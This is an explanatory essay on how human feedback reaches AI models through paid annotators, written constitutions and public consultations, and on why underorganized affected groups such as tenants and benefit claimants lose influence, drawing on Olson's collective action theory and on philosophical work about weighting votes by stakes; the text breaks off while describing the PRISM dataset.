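# Whose feedback trains AI models when the most affected groups are the least organized

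## How people's judgments reach an AI model, and why some groups are missing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by predicting what comes next in very large collections of text. After this stage, a model reproduces the patterns of that text, including abuse and prejudice. Developers therefore train it further to give responses that people judge to be good. They collect these judgments by paying people to compare responses, inviting members of the public to discuss how AI should behave, and publishing drafts for anyone to comment on. Governments also consult the public when they write rules for AI.

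These arrangements don't guarantee that the people who answer are those with the most at stake. An affected group is made up of people whose lives an AI system changes, whether or not they use it, such as tenants whom a landlord turns down on a chatbot's advice. Some affected groups have trade associations or unions, but others are underorganized, meaning that their members share an interest but have no organization with money, staff or standing to advocate for it. The point at which such a group loses its influence depends partly on how the training works.

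### From a rating to a model's behavior

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a rule to screen out applicants who have an eviction on record. The model produces two responses. One is a one-sentence rule. The other gives the same rule, plus a warning that eviction records can include cases the tenant won and a suggestion to ask the applicant first. Many landlords would find the warning preachy, but someone who has lost a flat over a dismissed case might think it the only useful part.

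Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of turning such disagreements into training. It relies on annotators, people whom developers pay to rate, rank or write example responses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. First, annotators rank the two responses. Second, if several annotators ranked the same pair, the developer combines their answers. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, a separate program that scores any response. Fourth, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

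Say ten annotators see the landlord's pair and seven prefer the short response. Under majority rule the dataset holds only "short beats long", and the other three have left no trace. A developer can instead keep the split. Reward models commonly rest on a formula in which the share of people who prefer one response depends on the gap *g* between the two scores:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A share of 70 percent corresponds to a gap of ln(7/3), about 0.85, between the two scores. The three dissenters still matter here, since the gap would be larger without them, but the last step can nearly erase their influence. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the higher-scoring response, and developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving far from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either response, the fully trained model's odds of giving the short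 one rather than the long one are (7/3)^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. These odds are 7 to 3 when β is 1, matching the annotators' split, and about 4,800 to 1 when β is 0.1.

The numbers above are invented, but *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) describes a real narrowing, in which RLHF reduces the variety of a model's outputs and confines them to the preferences of the group that supplied the feedback. Peter and Devlin also quote OpenAI's 2022 paper on the method, in which the researchers wrote that they had aligned their model to "a specific human reference group for a specific application". Because a reward model generalizes, a preference for short answers about tenants may also shape answers about job applicants or borrowers that no annotator saw. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the language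 model on the comparisons themselves, but it depends just as heavily on who made them.

Whether the three dissenters are making a mistake depends on what the annotators are there for, which Coyne finds developers rarely spell out. Dissent is an error if annotators are only applying the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time for, but if they are there to provide evidence of what a community thinks, the disagreement is part of that evidence. Coyne also allows that annotators might have some authority to decide, though only if they are a representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Quality checks tend to be designed for the first role. A developer who tests annotators against answers written by its own staff is measuring conformity, and an annotator whose answers reflect having been through housing court can look careless.

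### Written principles in place of ratings

A developer can also have another AI model compare the responses. The developer writes down principles, often called a constitution, and the judging model picks the response that fits them better. In a template from the research project *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the judging model receives the complete constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, then a prompt and several candidate responses. It must explain in two or three sentences which response is best under the constitution and end with that response's number. This process doesn't require anyone who has rented or owned a flat to look at the landlord's request.

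This method shifts human influence from annotators to the people who write the constitution. In a hypothetical training set of 100,000 comparisons, an annotator who makes 200 supplies 0.2 percent. A sentence in the constitution about fairness to people outside the conversation could affect any of the 100,000. So a group with one sympathetic drafter may gain more than a group with fifty annotators, and a group that cannot reach the drafters has lost most of its chance to influence the model.

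Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, after seeking comments from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. The previous constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one is an essay that explains its reasons, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That length makes it harder for outsiders to read. According to an Oxford notice, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic thinks the text is too hard for the general public, it should have produced a version that suits them.

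OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose changes, and dozens of employees have contributed text. Members of the public can send criticism, which OpenAI says has led to many changes, but only a group of employees from several departments approves the result. OpenAI also cautions that the Spec describes the behavior it wants and does not fully describe its training.

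AI developers still use human raters alongside written principles. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that its later training aims at the values in the constitution. The card also describes crowd workers, hired through data-work platforms, who choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the materials for the later training of its Gemini models, as did its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that developers now generally add a good deal of synthetic data generated from constitutions and specifications, while human feedback keeps a central role. The relative weight of the two is harder to establish. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it.

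### Three channels, and the people outside them

Paid annotators' judgments reach a model most directly, because developers can train on their choices. Annotators answer the questions a developer sets, usually by comparing two responses at a time.

Invited samples of the public are a second channel. Researchers or developers choose whom to approach, and may ask people to rate responses, propose principles or take part in an alignment assembly, an organized process in which members of the public deliberate or vote on how AI should behave. The scale varies a lot. Peter and Devlin review one project that ran focus groups with 44 people, another that collected preferences from 1,500 English speakers, and a third that is gathering views from about 15,000 people in five countries. In all the projects they review, participants advise and somebody else decides what the model becomes. (Anthropic and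 OpenAI have both run projects of this kind.)

In an open consultation, by contrast, a company or government publishes a question or a draft and anyone may reply, so the respondents select themselves. An advantage is that the organizer can hear from the people a proposal affects without first knowing who they are. But people can reply only if they notice the call, understand it and find the time.

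Of the people a chatbot affects, its users can reach the developer most easily. They can rate its answers, and Google states that it trains on some data from users of its products, subject to their settings. But users give this feedback individually. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) cites an analysis by Cooper and Zafiroglu which found that ChatGPT's feedback interface encourages quick, frequent ratings and discourages users from discussing or giving feedback together. The ratings also come only from people in the conversation. Our landlord can rate the short answer highly within seconds, while the applicant, who isn't a user, learns of a refusal days later and has no way to rate the answer.

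Other people never use the system but have it used on them. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) points to police facial recognition, which often performs poorly on brown and Black faces and has led to wrongful arrests, and to software that is supposed to read job candidates' emotions. The paper also discusses child welfare, where agencies use algorithms to help decide where a child will live. Caseworkers, foster families and foster youth all have a stake in that software, but they don't have the same means of defending their interests. Caseworkers may have a union to represent them, while a fourteen-year-old in foster care probably has to rely on a caseworker.

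Data workers provide judgments through the first channel, but their own views can still be missing from it. Peter and Devlin report that companies often outsource annotation to marginalized groups, reportedly in poor working conditions, and that strict quality requirements can lead to unpaid overtime. Under that pressure, annotators tend to give the answers they think the client expects. A developer could therefore hire people from an affected group and get answers that reflect the developer's own views. A task about tenants also gives the workers no opportunity to talk about their pay.

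### Why the larger group may stay silent

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a group with a lot at stake may never speak up, even if all its members are rational and agree on what they want. Anything the group wins, such as a lower tax or a fairer screening rule, goes to every member, whether or not they helped. Each member therefore weighs the time and money that helping would take against the difference their own help would make.

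In a hypothetical example, a government asks for comments on a rule for tenant-screening software. Writing a useful comment takes $50 worth of time and effort. Ten firms each stand to lose $1 million, and a million tenants each stand to gain $20. Together, the tenants have $20 million at stake, twice the firms' $10 million.

A comment costs $50 to write, so for a firm with $1 million at stake it is worth writing if it improves the chance of winning by more than 1 in 20,000. A tenant has only $20 at stake and would lose money even on a comment certain to decide the matter. If each of the million tenants gave five cents, they would raise $50,000, a hundred times what the ten firms spend on their comments. But someone would have to find a million people and collect the money, and tenants who gave nothing would benefit from the new rule anyway.

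Olson gave three reasons why size works against a group. As a group grows, each member's share of the gain shrinks, a few members are less likely to find it worthwhile to pay for everybody, and organizing gets more expensive. Firms in a small industry also have a motive to let others do the work, but it matters less because one firm with $1 million at stake would pay for all ten comments rather than see none written. In a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s, Olson found that 825 of 1,247 organizations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But the business community as a whole is itself a large group, and Olson thought it was no stronger than organized labor or the professions on broad national questions.

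The argument has limits, and Olson set out several of them himself. Elinor Ostrom notes that it soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", though that label is rather stronger than what Olson wrote. Large groups do organize when members get something that outsiders cannot have, which Olson called a selective incentive. His example was the American Medical Association, which offered doctors help with malpractice suits as well as its journal. Payment for annotation or for attending an assembly works the same way, which is one reason those channels can reach people who would never answer an open call.

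Olson's argument also does not apply to acts that take very little effort. He thought people vote and sign petitions because the effort is too small for them to notice. An online consultation that takes two clicks should therefore draw far more people than one that demands a reasoned comment on a long draft, though the drafters would learn much less from it. In a 1971 appendix, he also conceded that politicians in search of votes may look after people who have no lobby. Tenants can hope for that from a government, but the same reasoning does not extend to AI companies, because they do not stand for election.

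Some poor groups organize anyway. Olson named migrant farm laborers as people with urgent common interests, adding that "they have no lobby to voice their needs". In September 1965, the year his book came out, Filipino and Mexican American grape pickers around Delano, California, went on strike, and by 1970 their union had won contracts from the area's table-grape growers. Churches and other unions supported them, and shoppers across the country boycotted grapes though their own wages were not at stake. Olson admitted that his theory explained little about such philanthropic and religious motives. Large, poor groups can organize, but because they are large and poor, their silence is weak evidence that their members are content.

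### Four ways to lose influence

A group that is willing to give feedback can still lose its influence in four ways, and fixing one may not help with the others.

A group is *not invited* when the organizer never tries to reach it. A study that recruits only English speakers excludes everyone else, perhaps unintentionally. How much say outsiders are owed is a question for moral and political theory, but an organizer who chooses whom to invite has already given some answer to it.

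Members may receive the invitation and still be *unable to take part* because they lack the language, a computer or a free evening, or because they fear what an employer or landlord will do. A tenant who would have to spend $50 to protect $20 is also unable to take part in practice, though formally free to comment.

People who do take part are *not heard* if their views never enter the record in a usable way. Others may talk over them, the form may have no place for what they came to say, or they may give the client's opinion instead of their own, as Peter and Devlin describe annotators doing.

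A group that gets through all of this can still be *not counted*. Its members answer and the organizer records their answers accurately, but their views disappear when the answers are combined. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* describes a 2024 study in which average scores hid which models minority groups preferred. The same thing happened to the three annotators who wanted the warning about eviction records, and if two more like them had been hired, they would still have been outvoted seven to five.

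## Deciding who is affected and how much say each group should have

Annotators who lose a vote seven to five have a grievance only if their side deserved more weight than its numbers gave it. An organizer therefore needs some view of who should have a say, and how much, to tell whether a group has lost influence. Political philosophers have studied this question mainly for elections, and their answers differ widely. For an AI system, choosing one answer over another can reverse the result.

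### Who has a claim to a say

Most answers begin with the all-affected principle. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defines it as the principle that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if the decision affects her interests. The paper bases this on autonomy, the idea that people should control their own lives and share control over decisions that have to be collective. This definition doesn't specify whether the principle covers the people a decision actually affects, or those it probably or possibly affects. An organizer recruiting participants can't know in advance whose income a chatbot will cut, but counting everyone whose income it might cut would include anybody who could one day lose a job.

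The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to the people a law binds. It suits states better than AI companies, because a developer doesn't make laws and a tenant turned down on a chatbot's advice isn't legally under the developer's authority. Even for states, *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) finds serious difficulties with the principle and suggests treating it as a subset of the all-affected one.

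Both principles apply across national borders. Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that living near one another was only ever a proxy for how often and how deeply people affect each other, and is now a poor one. A developer that consults only its own country's residents about a model used worldwide relies on the same proxy.

### Equal votes, and votes in proportion to stakes

Suppose a benefits agency gives a chatbot to 95 caseworkers, and its advice determines whether 5 claimants with a document missing from their files get paid this month. The agency can set the chatbot to advise either stopping the payment until the document arrives or paying while a caseworker checks. Checking takes each caseworker half an hour, worth $15. A stopped payment costs each claimant $600. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that all 100 people vote for their own interest, which many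 real caseworkers would not do.

With one vote each, the claimants lose 95 to 5, and they could win only if at least 91 caseworkers didn't vote. Yet the claimants stand to lose $3,000 in total, and the caseworkers $1,425. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, argue that equal votes give everyone the same chance to influence the outcome, regardless of how strong their interests are. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, give an example based on a dispute over taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. If 10 percent of residents are renters who could lose their homes, and 90 percent are homeowners with a hundredth as much at stake, a majority vote rejects the plan even though it is worth over ten times as much to residents as rejecting it.

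Goodin offers a defense of equal votes for bodies that decide many matters. Someone with little at stake in one of a parliament's decisions may have a lot at stake in another, so people's total stakes may come out roughly even. He doubts that this works for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. The constitution of a general-purpose model is a little like a parliament's agenda, since it covers everything from medical advice to poetry. A benefits chatbot is much closer to the water board, because claimants have more to lose than caseworkers and the chatbot handles no other matter that would offset the difference.

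Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, would replace equal power with power in proportion to stakes. On their account, equal votes are right only in the special case where stakes are about equal. Where they plainly aren't, equal votes show little respect for the people with most to lose, since others with little at stake can overrule them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem. In a choice between options *x* and *y*, give person *i* the voting weight

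weight = | f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y)) |

where Iᵢ(x) is how well that person fares under *x*, and f is a function that can make a gain count for more when it goes to someone with little. If people vote for their own interests, the winning option is always the one with the higher total of f. The reason is simple: the weights on one side add up to what that side gains from its option, and the weights on the other side add up to what the other side loses.

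If f just measures dollars, a claimant's vote counts 40 times as much as a caseworker's, and the five claimants hold 68 percent of the influence. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey want stakes to reflect how well a person's life goes, and $600 matters more to someone poor. One way to allow for this is to let f be the logarithm of monthly income. If a claimant's income drops from $900 to $300, while a caseworker earning $4,000 loses $15 worth of time, the claimants' share of the influence rises to 94 percent.

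### Equal power spread over many decisions

Some egalitarians object to anyone having more total voting power than anyone else. Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, start from dual citizens, who can vote in two countries, and argue that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. They propose giving each person the same fixed amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect her.

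Applying this to the benefits case requires an assumption about what else people have at stake. Suppose the chatbot setting makes up 2 percent of a caseworker's stake in all collective decisions this year, and half of a claimant's. The five claimants then commit 2.5 votes in total and the caseworkers 1.9, so the claimants have 57 percent. But a claimant who also depends on public housing, a clinic and an immigration office may be able to spare only a tenth of a vote. If all five are in that position, their share falls to 21 percent and they lose. The more a person's life depends on public decisions, the less say she has in each one, which seems backwards.

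Angell and Huseby object to equal power over the world for a different reason. They imagine Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Each falls in love with someone in Australia and comes to care about Australian border rules. Because France is more powerful than Sweden, equal power over the world would mean that Albert's vote in Australia counts for less than Brita's, although the rules affect both of them equally. Angell and Huseby think this treats votes as goods to share out evenly, when their purpose is to give people influence over their own lives. Under their Independent Proportionality Criterion, a person's weight depends only on how much the decision at hand affects her compared with others, whatever votes she has elsewhere. In the benefits case, if effects are measured in dollars, the criterion again gives the claimants 68 percent of the weight.

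They also reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version, for three reasons. Extra votes for badly off people may not help them, because they may vote for policies that leave them worse off. The weights also rest on one theory of justice, which the voters did not choose. And someone whom a decision barely affects could outweigh someone whose life depends on it, just because the first is slightly worse off than justice requires. This last objection is hard to reconcile with the formula above, which gives a weight near zero to a person who fares much the same under both options.

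The complaint about relying on an unstated theory of justice is more serious, but it partly applies to Angell and Huseby as well. They answer the worry that rich people would gain extra votes through their investments by saying that autonomy matters more for those who have little of it. That answer also requires a judgment about who is badly off, and it would also raise the claimants' share above 68 percent.

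### Extra weight for small groups

A voting system can also favor a group simply because it is small. Under degressive proportionality, a larger group gets at least as many seats as a smaller one, but fewer per head. The European Parliament works roughly this way. *Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2012) lists Germany with 96 seats for 82.4 million people and Malta with 6 for 0.4 million, so a German member represents about thirteen times as many people as a Maltese member.

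Koriyama and colleagues justify this by assuming that each time people get their way, it adds less to their satisfaction than the time before. Members of a large group win often anyway, so an occasional loss lowers their satisfaction only a little, while a small group that always loses gains a lot from an occasional win. How far weights should move from population shares toward equality depends on how quickly the added satisfaction shrinks. If it doesn't shrink, weights should match population, and if only the worst-off person matters, every group should have the same weight. Penrose's older rule uses the square root of a group's size, which would give the claimants 19 percent.

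In a straight vote between two blocs, a group with 19 percent of the weight loses just as surely as one with 5 percent. In a two-country example, Koriyama and colleagues address this by letting the small country decide some of the disputed questions, chosen at random. A bigger limitation here is that the rule sets weights by group size without accounting for stakes. If the agency had 5 caseworkers and 95 claimants, the extra weight would go to the caseworkers.

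| Rule | 95 caseworkers together | 5 claimants together | Claimants' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Square root of group size | 9.7 | 2.2 | 19% |
| Same weight for each group | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Equal total power, if claimants can spend half of theirs here | 1.9 | 2.5 | 57% |
| Proportional to stakes in dollars | $1,425 | $3,000 | 68% |
| Proportional to stakes, with priority to the poor | 0.36 | 5.49 | 94% |

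### What the participants are there to do

All these rules assume that participants' votes should help decide the matter. Annotators often have a different job, and Coyne's three models of that job lead to different ideas of good representation.

Under the *extension* model, annotators stand in for the designers, so they don't need to be representative, and claimants have no special place among them. It makes sense for a developer to choose people who share its views. For its 2022 paper, OpenAI used 75 percent agreement with its researchers as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators.

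On the *evidence* model, annotators tell designers something the designers don't know, and the right mix of annotators depends on what the designers want to learn. To find harms, Coyne recommends a diverse group, because people in a given situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. A claimant may know that many casual employers never issue payslips, so a missing payslip is a poor sign of hidden income. Only one person needs to point this out, and the fact that 95 caseworkers didn't mention it isn't evidence against it. But if the designers want to know what a community thinks, they should sample each group within it in proportion to its size. A survey of these 100 people should count the claimants as 5 percent, however much they have at stake, since otherwise it would misreport what the 100 think.

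On the *authority* model, annotators are something like a small legislature, and designers have reason to follow even the decisions they disagree with. Because nobody elected these annotators, Coyne wants them to be randomly selected and representative. Random selection is fair in one sense, but it can easily miss a small group. If the agency drew ten people at random from its 100, there would be a 58 percent chance of getting no claimants. A panel without claimants shows why somebody might hold a view Coyne notes, that minorities should have some influence even when their numbers alone wouldn't earn it.

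Coyne advises developers to split the work by question and use whichever model fits. For the benefits chatbot, whether it states the eligibility rules correctly is a factual question, so it calls for people who know the rules or have dealt with them. Designers can mostly decide its tone, though whether a phrase is insulting depends on what the community finds insulting. Reasonable people disagree about whether to stop payments in doubtful cases, and no expert can settle the question, so it is a candidate for the authority model. This is where the weights in the table matter. Coyne also warns against claiming one model while using another. A developer that calls its annotators representatives but overrules them whenever it likes can seem to share the blame for a harm while keeping all the control.

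### Whoever measures the stakes

The obvious objection to weighting by stakes is that it gives power to whoever measures them. In the benefits case, there are 19 caseworkers for every claimant, so the claimants win as long as each has more than 19 times as much at stake as a caseworker. An agency that wanted to stop payments would only have to value a claimant's loss at under $285 instead of $600. It could do that without lying outright, for instance by assuming that most claimants will get the money back later.

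Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that a vote is still necessary because stakes measure how strongly a decision affects people's interests, not which option would serve them better. Weighting votes by stakes therefore leaves the result open when opinion within each group is mixed. But when everyone can guess which side each group will take, as here, choosing the weights comes close to choosing the winner.

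Estimates of stakes can be rough. Flanigan and colleagues compare the total benefit of the best option with that of the option a vote selects. Without any information on stakes, this ratio can be arbitrarily bad under any voting rule that doesn't use chance. Weighting votes by stakes limits the ratio under some rules, and if the estimates are off by up to a given factor, the limit grows by at most that factor. Rough estimates can still produce the wrong winner, but they make an enormous loss much less likely. An organizer can also publish the break-even point, where the result would change. People may never agree on whether a month's income is worth 40 or 60 times as much as half an hour of work, but the result depends only on whether it's worth more than 19 times as much.

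Refusing to measure stakes also involves a judgment, because giving each person one vote treats their stakes as equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that every election so far has used unequal weights, because people outside the electorate get a weight of zero. An agency that asks only its caseworkers how the chatbot should behave has given claimants a weight of zero, usually without discussing it.

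Participants could also reveal their own stakes. Goodin says that simply asking them would invite exaggeration. Flanigan and colleagues propose instead that people vote on several issues at once and divide a limited budget of influence among them, so that giving one issue more weight leaves less for the others. Their example pairs a decision about public transit, which matters most to people without cars, with one about which potholes to fix. Because everyone gets the same budget, though, the method undercounts people with a lot at stake in every issue, the same problem claimants had under Goodin and Tanasoca's rule. Choosing the issues carefully can reduce this problem, but it gives whoever chooses them some of the power that the measurer had. In the original form of Posner and Weyl's quadratic voting, as Flanigan and colleagues describe it, people buy votes with money, and each extra vote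 costs more than the last. Poorer people would probably buy fewer, however much they cared.

Guerrero, in *Power Inversion Democracy*, would measure power instead. Each voter gets a score for economic, social and epistemic power (influence over what others believe), and a lower score means a stronger vote. Guerrero suggests that the score could be based on income and wealth that people already report for tax, which would limit the cost and intrusion. But having little power is not the same as having a lot at stake. Suppose the agency ranked its 100 people by power and gave them votes rising in strength from 1 for the most powerful to 100 for the least. If the claimants were the five least powerful, their share of the vote would rise from 5 percent to just under 10.

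The objection is a good reason to keep weights coarse and public, and to have someone other than the developer or the agency set them. It is a weaker reason for equal votes, which here give the same result as the most self-serving estimate the agency could make.

### Indirect stakes, and people who cannot speak for themselves

People beyond the 100 in the example also have something at stake. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) defines "secondary stakeholders" as people who influence AI systems and are influenced by them, but only indirectly. Its examples include Hollywood writers who went on strike partly over AI, and people whose online posts end up as training data. Former claimants whose case notes helped to train the chatbot would be in a similar position. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers to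 explore what it would take for such people to participate properly. They argue that people need to be informed before they can consent, and that consent still falls short of being able to shape the result. On this view, a former claimant who doesn't know her file was used can't consent, let alone shape the chatbot.

The all-affected principle weighs effects by their size, however indirect they are, so many tiny effects can add up. Suppose the agency's budget comes from a million taxpayers. Stopping the five payments saves them $3,000, or 0.3 cents each. If stakes are measured in dollars and the taxpayers are included, their total stake equals the claimants' loss, the claimants' share drops from 68 to 40 percent, and the payments stop. If stakes depend on the logarithm of income, and the taxpayers earn $4,000 a month like the caseworkers, the claimants still hold 83 percent. Whom to include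 can therefore matter as much as how to weight them, and an organizer who measures stakes in dollars may let many barely affected people outvote the few who can't pay their rent.

Other people have a large stake but can't express it. If a claimant has a three-year-old, a stopped payment affects the child at least as much as the parent. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes, and that people should represent themselves wherever they can. Where they can't, their share of power should go to the trustee most likely to take proper account of their interests. For next month's groceries, that is probably the parent. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would spread the representation of children's long-term political interests across all voters rather than leave it to parents alone.

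Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also let people take over their own share gradually. A fourteen-year-old in foster care might hold part of it, with a trustee holding the rest. Age is an imperfect guide to competence, but most children mature at similar ages, so using it doesn't stigmatize anyone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suspect that modern societies are too quick to decide for adults with cognitive disabilities, and would give many of these adults most or all of the ordinary rights of citizens.

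The hard part is finding a trustee, advocate or proxy without a conflict of interest. A caseworker may know a foster child's circumstances better than any other adult. But in the benefits example, each caseworker saves half an hour if the payments stop, so the person best informed about the child would also be voting on the other side.

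## Recruiting and screening paid annotators

Developers want annotators who write well, follow instructions and get through a lot of comparisons. They are rarely looking for people to represent or speak for others. A developer picks a labor platform, decides which countries and languages to recruit in, tests the applicants, tells those who pass what to look for, and drops those whose answers look careless. Developers make these choices for ordinary business reasons, but any of them can remove a viewpoint.

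### Platform, country and language

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers wrote that annotators should include members of the groups a model will affect. Twenty-one of their own annotators answered a voluntary survey, and those respondents leaned White and American.

For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that 19 of them answered questions about themselves. Of these, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and 89 percent had a degree. The group probably included few, if any, people like a sixty-year-old benefits claimant who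 left school at sixteen.

Platforms also keep records of past work. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, lets a client reject a worker's answer and refuse to pay for it. Rejections lower the worker's approval rate, and other clients use that rate to decide who sees their tasks. If one client rejects an annotator's unusual answers because they look careless, other clients may never receive answers from that annotator.

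*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says that on Mechanical Turk, Anthropic invited only US-based workers with the site's "master" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record. The company had tried the site's general and international workers, but spot checks suggested their work was considerably worse. It didn't study the difference systematically, so some of the work may have seemed poor because the English or the opinions were unfamiliar.

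Language narrows the pool further. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says annotators are supposed to have a good education and excellent English, and over 96 percent of InstructGPT's training data was in English. A claimant who deals with the benefits agency in Spanish could have judged almost none of it. Screeners might also have rejected a claimant with halting English for her writing style before they saw her opinions.

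### The screening test

To screen applicants for the InstructGPT work, OpenAI asked them to flag text that might upset people, rank a model's responses, write answers to delicate requests, and name the topics or cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. The last question was a substitute for recruiting by group, since OpenAI could not legally hire on demographic criteria. For the flagging and ranking tests, OpenAI set a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with its researchers.

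A cutoff like this can reject a careful annotator. Suppose a ranking test has 100 pairs of responses, 30 of them about benefits. A caseworker agrees with the researchers on 90 percent of the pairs. A claimant agrees on 90 percent of the other 70 pairs but only 30 percent of the benefits pairs, because she knows what happens when a payment stops. She scores 72 percent and fails. If only 10 pairs had been about benefits, she would have scored 84 percent and passed, but the test would have included few questions on the subject she knows.

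Seventy-five percent is also hard to reach in this kind of work. The annotators OpenAI hired agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other at about the same rate on the earlier summarization project.

Some evidence suggests that the screening changed little. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same companies without testing them, and these annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. They agreed with one another slightly more often, 77 percent of the time. But InstructGPT beat GPT-3 easily, and people with opposite views on benefits can all prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often doesn't. Both groups also came through the same two companies, so the comparison doesn't show what people those companies never reached would prefer.

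Anthropic took almost the opposite approach that year. It judged annotators mainly on their writing, assuming that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its responses. It didn't filter them by agreement, and its researchers later found that they agreed with the annotators only about 63 percent of the time. This let more disagreement into the data, but about 20 workers had produced around 80 percent of that data when Anthropic chose its regular annotators. Anthropic also discarded comparisons in which the annotator had only the faintest preference, then weighted the rest equally, however strong the preference.

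### What the instructions tell annotators to value

Annotators who pass the test still have to apply the client's rules. While OpenAI was collecting training data for InstructGPT, it told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead. The same person could therefore rank the same two responses differently a few months apart, even if her own views hadn't changed.

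The evaluation instructions suggested settling borderline cases by asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". If a landlord asks for a rule to screen tenants, this question encourages the annotator to imagine being the landlord. The instructions also told annotators to mark down responses likely to harm end users, whom they described as the people the task will affect most. That description doesn't fit a tenant-screening rule, because the landlord is the end user but the rule affects the tenant most.

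Anthropic mostly let annotators decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. That gives them more room to dissent, but annotators under the kind of pressure Peter and Devlin describe would probably still guess what the client wanted.

### Quality checks that remove dissenters

Some annotators paid by the task click through without reading, and developers have good reason to remove them. Many common methods for doing this look for annotators with unusual answers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three of these methods on two datasets in which other checks had already identified the careless workers, or spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of the work.

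The spammer-removal methods did best when they removed fewer than 5 percent of annotators, well below the true share of spammers. Beyond that point, they often removed people who simply disagreed, and the average rating moved further from that of the genuine annotators. On the Mechanical Turk survey, none of the methods identified spammers more accurately than treating everyone as genuine.

Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, whereas the methods assume that spammers answer at random. Suppose most annotators call 80 of 100 chatbot responses safe and 20 harmful. A spammer who clicks "safe" every time agrees with the majority on 80. A claimant who reads every response and calls the same 20 harmful, plus 24 others, agrees on 76. A filter based on agreement would remove the claimant before the spammer.

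*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that estimates each annotator's competence while allowing subgroups to have different right answers. In tests, it found the right answers for both a majority and a minority that had a quarter as much data, and it judged competence about equally well in both groups. It can still fail when very few minority annotators see an item, because their disagreement then looks much like spam. Coyne would stop using agreement to test annotators who are meant to represent the public, because members of the public disagree with each other.

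A group can disappear from an annotation team even if no single step screens out most of its members. Suppose claimants make up 5 percent of potential annotators, and that recruitment, the language requirement, the screening test and the quality checks each keep 80 percent of other people but only 60 percent of claimants. After all four steps, claimants are 1.6 percent of the pool, and a team of 40 drawn from it has about an even chance of including none.

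The data wouldn't reveal the loss of minority annotators. To save money, OpenAI had most of the InstructGPT comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so there was usually no second opinion to compare. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to annotators from a minority when a text mainly affects that minority, but a developer can do this only if some of those annotators are still in the pool.

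### PRISM: what happens when a different panel chooses

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to recruit far more widely and to record who gave each answer. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a platform for research studies, and paid them £9 an hour. The participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and they were still disproportionately White, Western and educated. The researchers matched the US and UK samples to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't crowd out the others.

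Participants described themselves in a survey. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something connected to their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models, drawn from 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a sliding scale, which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100, and continued talking to the model they rated highest.

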